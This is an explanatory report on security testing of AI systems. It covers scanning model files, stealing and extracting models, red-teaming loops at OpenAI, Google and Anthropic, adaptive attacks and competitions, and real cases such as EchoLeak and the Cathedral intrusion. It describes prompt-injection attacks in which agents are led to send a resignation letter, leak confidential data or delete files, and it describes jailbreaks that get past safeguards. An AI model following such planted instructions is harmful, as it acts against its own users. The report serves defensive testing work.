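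ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, mostly just printing text. Another nine needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, four were broken and one contained no attack. Ali and Case don't count any of the 37 as classification errors, which is reasonable for a tool that looks for harm. But if the support company forbids model files to run unexpected code, a file that prints a message still breaks that rule, and it may be an attacker's trial run.

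Attackers can also hide code from static scanners by changing how a file is compressed or named. Ali and Case tried five kinds of compression with one common format, and all four static scanners missed the code every time. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Picklescan flagged a malicious file when its name ended in .pkl or .pt but classified the same file as "not a pickle" when the name ended in .json or .keras. ModelShield checks what code does when it runs, so it caught all 29 of the disguises Ali and Case tested, but it can miss code that waits for a certain date or input. Using both kinds of scanner makes sense, and ModelShield's median time of 12.3 seconds per model is short enough for a company that adds a few models a month.

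No scan or signature shows that the model behaves well. A file in a safe format with a valid signature can contain weights that someone trained to let certain attacks through. The company still has to run the filter against its own test tickets, although those tests may also miss a hidden trigger.

### Serving software and libraries

Serving software loads a model, receives requests and returns the answers. The factory runs this software on its own server, together with dozens of libraries. Suppose an assessor finds that one library has a publicly known flaw that lets anyone on the factory's network run code on the server. Its maintainers released a fix eight months ago, but nobody at the factory knew the server contained that library, because it had come with another library.

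The factory first needs an inventory of its components, including those that come bundled with other components. Software developers call this a bill of materials, and the CycloneDX standard has a version that also covers models and datasets. NIST's outline similarly suggests including machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model settings in an organisation's record of its approved configuration.

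The factory can then pin each component to an exact version and hash. This keeps out malicious new releases, but it also keeps known flaws in place until someone changes the pin. The factory therefore needs a deadline for updates, such as seven days for a serious flaw reachable over the network. A scanner can compare the inventory with lists of known flaws every night.

The team can test the scanner by adding an old library with a known flaw to a test build and checking whether the scanner reports it. The team should also record how long the report takes to reach someone who can act on it, since even accurate reports are of little use if they go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

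After an update, the tester has to check the running server as well as the files on its disk, because a program can keep using the old version of a library in memory until it restarts. The tester should list the library versions the program has loaded, then repeat the harmless part of the original attack and confirm that it fails. The factory should also rerun its 500 trusted cases because, according to NIST's outline, minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. For example, an update that fixes the flaw but changes how the software rounds sensor readings could cause missed failures.

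Another test checks for dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package with the same name as one of a company's private packages and the installer fetches the attacker's version. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes that each package carry two signatures, one from its publisher and one from the registry that accepted it, so that an installer could reject a package from the wrong registry. The factory can test its installer by placing a harmless package in an imitation public registry, with the same name as a private package and a higher version number, and checking that the build ignores it.

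The factory should also test what happens when input contains commands. NIST recommends checking incoming data for them, much as programmers check for SQL injection. It notes that even a command that can't run may help an attacker learn how the system responds. A tester can put harmless command-like text in a pump's name and check that the software stores it as text and records the attempt.

Scanners miss uncatalogued flaws and report many flaws in code the factory never uses. They also can't examine software that runs on another company's servers.

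### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, entered Anthropic's internal systems through such software while taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside testers. Cathedral says in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) that its AI agents found ways in through third-party sales, HR and IT tools within 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

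Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that these systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic says the researchers did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools. This and Cathedral's 12-hour figure could both be true if Cathedral counted only the time its agents took to find the route that worked.

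The companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around important American technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

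Each company benefits from its own version of events, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Neither has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the attack was. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant and common problem that is difficult to solve, but that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His assessment seems fair because, even by Anthropic's account, strangers read internal data through tools the company had chosen to connect.

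According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This leaves open how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. It disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

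The support company could learn from this without attacking any vendor. It can list every outside service that connects to its systems, such as its email host and payroll tool, and record what each connection can read. A tester then uses an account with the same permissions as one of those connections to try to reach invented customer records. The account should reach only what the service needs, and someone should notice the attempt and revoke the account within a set time. The test measures how much damage a compromised vendor could do, but not how likely a break-in is.

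### Stolen weights and copied models

An attacker may steal the model to use it without paying or to study it for weaknesses. NIST's outline warns that stolen information about a model can help attackers plan more sophisticated attacks. Someone who has the factory's model could try millions of false sensor readings in private until one hides a failing pump.

Suppose assessors find that any engineer at the factory can download the current model from the live server. To restrict this, the factory can give the service an account that can load the model but can't write to shared folders or connect to the internet. A separate account publishes new versions, and two people must approve before anyone copies a model out.

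Limiting the speed of outgoing data can also help if the model is large. Copying a 140 GB language model over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about three hours, so staff who respond within 30 minutes could stop the transfer before more than about 16% of the model has been copied. The factory's model is only 20 MB and could be copied in under two seconds, so the network has to block the transfer before it starts.

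To test whether someone could steal the model file, the team sets up an isolated copy of the server and replaces the model with a dummy file of the same size, filled with random numbers. Testers try to get the file out of the network, first with an ordinary engineer's account and then with the service's account. They might upload it to a personal storage account, attach it to an email, copy it into a backup, or encrypt it and send it in small pieces. For each route, they record whether the system blocked the attempt, how much data left the network and how long staff took to respond. The system passes if no complete copy gets out and every attempt appears in the logs.

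The exercise can't show what a person with two approvals would do, or whether someone could carry off a disk. It also covers only the routes testers think of. If staff can recognize the dummy from its name or location, they may respond more quickly than they would to a real theft.

#### Copying through queries

Model extraction requires only queries, not the file. Suppose the factory also sells forecasts to other plants over the internet. A customer could copy a simple model with very few queries. If the forecast *y* is a weighted sum of 12 readings plus a constant,

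$$y = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{12}x_{12}$$

there are 13 unknown numbers, and 13 well-chosen queries with exact answers reveal all of them. No practical limit on queries would prevent that. The factory could instead return only "low", "medium" or "high", which gives away much less per query but is also less useful to customers who want to rank their pumps.

More complex models usually take more queries to copy, so monitoring has a better chance of detecting the attempt. The factory can cap each customer's queries and look for readings that no real pump would produce, such as a series in which only the temperature changes, one degree at a time. To set the cap, a tester with an ordinary customer account tries to build a copy and measures how often it agrees with the original on new readings. If the copy agrees 80% of the time after 2,000 queries and 95% after 50,000, and customers normally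 send 500 a month, a monthly cap of 1,000 is a reasonable start. The tester should then repeat the test with the queries spread over ten accounts, since a cap on each account may not stop a customer who opens several.

Some attackers want the training data rather than the model. Kressel and colleagues argue that once a model has been trained on sensitive information, its owner has to treat the model as sensitive too. The support company's copy tuned on old tickets therefore needs the same protection as the tickets, including when developers use it for testing.

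The company can check for leaks by adding a few invented tickets to the tuning data for a test copy, each with a name and address that occur nowhere else. Testers try to get the model to repeat them. They should start by giving it part of a ticket, because extraction works better when the attacker already knows more, according to NIST's catalogue of attacks. If the model completes an invented address, it could probably do the same with a real one. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that real details are safe, because each invented address appeared in only one ticket and the model may have memorised a real customer's details that appeared in dozens.

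## Searching for attacks and repairing defences continuously

A regression suite contains only attacks that somebody has already found. Attackers keep inventing new ones, and every new model or tool may allow attacks that the suite doesn't cover. Some large AI developers therefore search for attacks continuously and fix the weaknesses they find.

### How OpenAI attacks its own browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser (unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue). In agent mode, a model views web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. It may encounter hostile text in an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document or any web page, and it can do much of what the user can, including sending money and deleting files. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for prompt injection attacks and the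 security update that resulted.

The attacker is itself a language model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A search works like this:

1. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email containing instructions for the agent, and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
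3. The attacker model uses the trace to revise the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. It settles on a final version, and the training uses the result to improve the attacker model.

The trace is much more useful than knowing only that the attack failed. For example, it might show that the agent read the instructions but decided they didn't come from the user, in which case the next draft can look more official. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, which gives its own attacker an advantage over outside attackers. The company chose reinforcement learning partly because a harmful task can take many steps, with no sign of whether it has worked until the end.

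In OpenAI's published example, the attacker model planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email while working on this and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

The support agent's main controls would not have prevented this. That agent only needs to answer the person who wrote the ticket, so the company could stop it from choosing the recipient. A browser agent has to be able to write to anyone the user names, and a chief executive is a normal recipient. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's judgement than the support company needs to.

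### OpenAI's repairs and the evidence for them

When the search finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. It released one retrained model to all Atlas users. The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI doesn't list those changes, but it says it has used traces to find possible improvements to monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and other parts of the system. Staff can also add techniques used by real attackers to the same process.

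OpenAI has shown that the search finds real problems. It reports that the attacker model led the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. But it did not give success rates from before or after the update, or say how often the retrained agent wrongly ignores a genuine request. Its claims that the process makes Atlas more robust and finds attacks before outsiders use them are plausible but unproven.

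The company doesn't claim to have solved the problem and doubts that anyone ever fully will. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, to check what they are confirming, and to avoid broad requests such as telling it to review their email and do whatever is needed.

### Gemini before and after retraining

Google DeepMind published attack success rates in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Gemini 2.0 with Gemini 2.5, which the company had trained to resist attacks. Both models are now old, but the comparison is unusually detailed.

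In each trial, an invented conversation contained a private detail such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini made a correct tool call that would pass the private detail to the attacker. Since a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said earlier, the researchers developed each attack on one set of conversations and tested it on another.

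They used three automated methods to search for attacks:

- **Actor-critic:** one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the harmful call.
- **Beam search:** a program adds random pieces of text to a plain demand and keeps those that raise this probability.
- **Tree of attacks (TAP):** a model rewrites the most promising attacks, judging them by how closely Gemini's response resembles the desired call. This method needs only Gemini's output.

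An attacker could develop a highly successful attack on the unprotected Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

To retrain the model, the researchers gave another program successful attacks from all three methods as examples, and it generated many thousands more. To get good responses to these attacks, they warned Gemini in the prompt not to expose private information, then kept only the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. Training on these responses taught the model to behave as if the prompt contained the warning. The researchers also used reinforcement learning.

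The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the resistance carried over to an unfamiliar tool:

| Tool and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
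| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but TAP still worked almost every time with the calendar, and an attacker who could choose a method would choose TAP. Retraining worked best against random-looking text and less well against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues suspect this is partly because Gemini 2.5 is more capable, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

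They also ran 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. If they had stopped there, they would have thought Gemini 2.5 was much more secure than it was. The support company's regression suite can overstate security in the same way.

Putting the warning after the untrusted text, a much simpler measure, worked better in the worst case, reducing the 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone, without any retraining, had held the same attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. However, the warning may also stop an agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example when sending a passport number to a travel agent.

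Retraining can also make a model less useful, but Shi and colleagues found no sign of this. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, although an overall score could hide a decline on a particular kind of task.

### Anthropic's prompt injection results

Anthropic also trains its models on injections in simulated web pages, and rewards them for refusing to comply. Classifiers scan untrusted text before the model acts on it, and a human red team looks for new attacks. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment:

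| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing the old safeguards with the improved ones cut successful attacks by about four fifths for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Without safeguards, moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut them by about two fifths. Anthropic still considered a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

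Attacks are more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. The risk also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, the next model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, an attacker had a 57.1% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, even with safeguards.

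The figures were much lower by July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a public competition. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's models had hardly improved between versions on this test. The OpenAI figures come from a competitor and don't measure Atlas, which has its own training and safeguards.

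The benchmark also uses a fixed collection of attacks, so Anthropic added tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model and safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
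| Opus 4.8 with injection detectors | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 alone | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with injection detectors | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

Only about 45 of 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 alone succeeded, but the successes were spread over almost a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios would matter more to a persistent attacker.

These results may also overstate Opus 5's resistance to attack. Shade had been trained on the same scenarios, but against earlier models. The test therefore resembles the one in which Gemini 2.5 scored 18%, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. On the other hand, real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario, and 200 attempts could attract attention. In earlier system cards, Anthropic had reported on live competitions in which people attacked the newest model, but the one for Opus 5 was not yet ready.

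The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the rule of three implies that up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

Anthropic repeats such tests for its new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covers prompt injection.

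### UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards

An outside organisation can also act as the attacker. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological misuse, such as developing weapons. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
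- versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails
- its internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the ability to have individual protections switched off, and exemption from account bans

Testers can switch off one protection to reach the next. Similarly, the support company's tests include a customer who has already passed the sender check.

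UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and the testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change its products' code or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI also measured and improved its monitoring using the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found against it. Tests of the complete products also revealed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and that a test of the model alone would have missed.

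According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. The evidence is weaker than for Gemini because OpenAI gave no success rates. The bans were also switched off during the tests, so the testers did not have to evade them. A real attacker might try to evade them by spreading the work over many accounts.

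OpenAI argues that ongoing cooperation of this kind can achieve more than a single test before release. But it requires specialists on both sides to work for months, which few companies could arrange for each product.

### Learning from a few new jailbreaks

Developers can also prepare to respond quickly when a new jailbreak gets through. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways of doing this. In the most promising one, a model generates many variants of a few examples of each new jailbreak, and developers use them to fine-tune a guard, which is a separate model that screens requests. Without the variants, the guard might learn only the exact wording of the examples.

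The retrained guard blocked far more attacks, both of the kinds in its training examples and of other kinds, but refused modestly more harmless requests. The variants were important for blocking unfamiliar jailbreaks. Akhi's small injection detector also improved greatly after training on only 24 new examples. Both results suggest a defence can improve quickly once someone has discovered the attack.

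That discovery may come too late. A jailbreak that nobody reports or notices remains open, and the researchers list real-time detection among the problems that need more work. Rapid response therefore suits harms that build up through repetition, such as fraud, better than harms that need only one success. For example, if someone has already used a jailbreak to get usable instructions for a weapon, they still have the instructions after it is blocked the next day.

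AI developers have since put the idea into practice. Anthropic helped fund the research, and its protections against chemical and biological misuse of Claude Opus 5 include classifiers, a bug bounty and rapid-response options for jailbreaks. OpenAI calls its work on Atlas a "rapid response loop", but it tries to find attacks itself before anyone uses them.

### Choosing who searches and how to repair

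A developer's own team can use the model's reasoning, run thousands of simulations and pass an attack to the engineers the same day. But it may share the engineers' assumptions, and its employer decides which results to publish. Outsiders are more likely to try something the team hasn't considered. Anthropic says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems, which is a good reason not to automate the whole search. UK AISI's work shows that outsiders can also have deep access, but the public still relies largely on OpenAI's account of the results. A contract that lets the testers publish their own findings would strengthen this evidence.

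Repairing a defence with a filter or a new instruction is usually quicker than retraining and, in the results from Google and Anthropic, was sometimes more effective, but it may also interfere with legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the safeguards to block too much at first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, so users could still get an answer. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic again temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms.

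A sensible order is to add a broad filter immediately, then narrow it once retraining or a software change has fixed the cause. Developers should retest before narrowing the filter, because it may be hiding a failed repair.

The support company can't retrain its provider's model, but it can run a small version of this process. A second model can write hostile tickets, and the isolated copy of the agent can serve as the simulator by returning the replies and tool logs. The search would be more useful for finding harms the code doesn't prevent, such as false refund promises, than for testing record theft, because the model no longer decides who can access records. The company can then adjust its filter and standing instructions, or make the application hold any reply that mentions a refund.

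### How often to search

The TAP attacks on Gemini 2.5 each took 2,160 queries to develop. If one trial of the support agent costs five cents, a search of that size costs $108. Training an attacker model as OpenAI did costs far more, but a company can use an existing model for the search.

More frequent searches shorten the time that a weakness stays open. Suppose a weakness appears at a random moment, the company searches every *T* days, each search has an independent chance *q* of finding it, and a repair takes *R* days. On average, the weakness is open for

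$$T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)+R \text{ days}$$

The average wait for the next search is *T*/2, and each search that misses the weakness adds another *T* days.

| Days between searches | Chance that a search finds the weakness | Days to repair | Average days open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 14 | 29 |
| 7 | 100% | 14 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 100% | 2 | 17 |
| 30 | 50% | 14 | 59 |
| 7 | 50% | 14 | 24.5 |

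If every search finds the weakness, shortening the repair from 14 days to two helps about as much as searching weekly instead of monthly. A quick filter may therefore be a better choice than more searches, provided it blocks the attack. If searches often miss the weakness, searching more frequently makes a bigger difference. The company should also search whenever it changes the model, tools or instructions, since new weaknesses are most likely to appear then.

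### Defences that fit only the developer's own attacker

The formula fails if every search misses the same weakness. An attacker model that writes only in English won't find an attack that works only in Finnish, however often the company runs it. Retraining can make this worse, because the agent gets better at resisting the same attacker model, and the attacker's falling success rate looks like general progress.

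The Gemini results are open to this doubt because all three attack methods in the final test had also supplied training examples, although the researchers kept some tools, conversations and private details out of the training data. The results therefore show how well the defence worked with a new tool, but not how well it would work against a new method of attack. A stricter test would have left one attack method out of the training data, much as the support company withholds attachment attacks from its developers.

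A developer can restart the search against each repaired version, using a different attacker model and different instructions. It can also report the success rate of the strongest attack method alongside the average, since the average improves even if only a weak method gets weaker. Attacks found by customers, through bug bounties or by independent researchers who attack published defences are especially valuable, because they show what the automated search missed. The developer should find out why the search missed an attack before adding it to the training data. If the attacker model never tried that kind of attack, both the attacker model and the agent need changing.

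## How well tests anticipate real attackers

Companies hope that testing will find vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Experiments can measure how much one kind of test misses that another finds. In deployed systems, researchers have found some vulnerabilities first and attackers have found others, but calculating a success rate from these cases is much harder.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

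Testers prepare fixed attacks in advance and send them unchanged, whereas they revise adaptive attacks in response to the defence. Regression suites contain mostly fixed attacks.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, compared standard attacks on AI agents with new ones it had developed with UK AISI. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to the attacks in *AgentDojo*. The testers developed the new attacks on a random selection of *AgentDojo*'s office tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, so a real attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the system.

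The testers also made 25 attempts at each of five goals, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts, but some goals were much easier than others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately, since a rare theft of files can matter more than frequent harmless emails.

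Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations then tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke most of them more than 90% of the time. These are some of their results against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
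|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
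| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* had succeeded only about 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that relied on those figures would have thought it was almost safe.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one person succeeded in each of them. The comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts, but it shows that the search missed attacks that people could find.

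Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. They gave the attackers large computing budgets and gave the automated search access to each filter's confidence level. Many real attackers have neither advantage, so these success rates do not predict what would happen to a company that used one of the defences.

### Public competitions

Competitions attract many attackers with different ideas, which partly makes up for the blind spots of a single team. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran such a competition with UK AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, across 22 models and 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about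 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Most models produced nearly all of the behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

In a second competition with a harder task, attackers had to plant text that made an agent do something harmful without telling the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

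Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which usually isn't true of a real attacker. But they could plant text only once in each conversation, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the rates partly reflect where they put their effort.

When 2,679 of the successful attacks were rerun on all the models, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a test suite built from attacks on a weak model, but that would be little evidence that it resists other attacks. Attacks collected from strong models are a better source of tests, though there are fewer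 of them (only 44 of the 2,679 came from Opus 4.5).

A model's general ability didn't reliably predict its resistance to attacks in either competition, so a company can't infer one from the other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a supplement to benchmarks because people look for new attacks and tailor them to the target. Gray Swan has repeated the second competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

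### Results on 2026 models

By autumn 2026 these competitions had become less informative about the strongest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that attacks saved from the second competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They wanted to know whether this meant developers had solved the problem.

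The attacker consisted of 16 agents working in eight teams of two. Each agent drafted injections, tested them on the target and saw how close they came. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each agent could make 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, the target might record someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session.

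The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, depending on the model that powered the attacking agents:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
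| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

The weaker attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, while the stronger one, given more attempts, succeeded in a third of them. An adaptive test can therefore also be misleading if the real attacker has a better model than the tester.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user. The researchers switched off the defences Google puts around its models, and a model may be more willing to record a blood pressure reading than to send out a password. In a smaller trial with those defences on, a version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios, using up to 25 attempts and a different attacking model. An existing open-source attacker succeeded in 2.

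Other tests from 2026 show a similar gap. *SIR* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, and compares a fixed, hand-written attack with an attacker that learns from its failures:

| Target | Fixed attack | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

The fixed attack would have led a buyer to choose Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 against the learning attacker.

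Fixed attacks still expose weaknesses in many models that companies use. In *INFUSE* (2026), these attacks succeeded in 15% to 20% of runs on average, depending on the grader. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, three times as often as the smaller GPT-5-Nano. A company that chooses an older or cheaper model can learn a lot from a standard test suite before paying for more elaborate tests.

### Flaws that researchers found first

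EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot could retrieve the email and send confidential data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft started repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

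This success for testing came late, when thousands of companies were already using Copilot. The flaw then stayed at least partly open for about four months after it was reported. Microsoft had protections at several points along the attack route, including a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the program could load images. The researchers got past each one. Any tests Microsoft had run on the separate protections had not led it to close the whole route.

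According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), attacks using the similar ShadowLeak flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a customer who monitored only its own computers might not have seen the theft. A report that nobody exploited a flaw is therefore weak evidence if the records available to check would not have shown an attack.

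### Attacks that came first

Attackers have also used some weaknesses before defenders were ready for them, as with the malicious model file on Hugging Face described earlier.

Attackers have also tried prompt injection outside demonstrations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found malicious websites with hidden instructions meant to delete data, make unauthorised payments or extract sensitive information. It also reported its first case of an attacker using a website to try to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. These findings show what attackers wanted, but not that any agent followed the instructions.

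Google also searched Common Crawl, a large archive of public web pages, for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. SecurityWeek reports that Google found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that most of the injections seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. One injection tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's machine, but Google thought it was unlikely to work.

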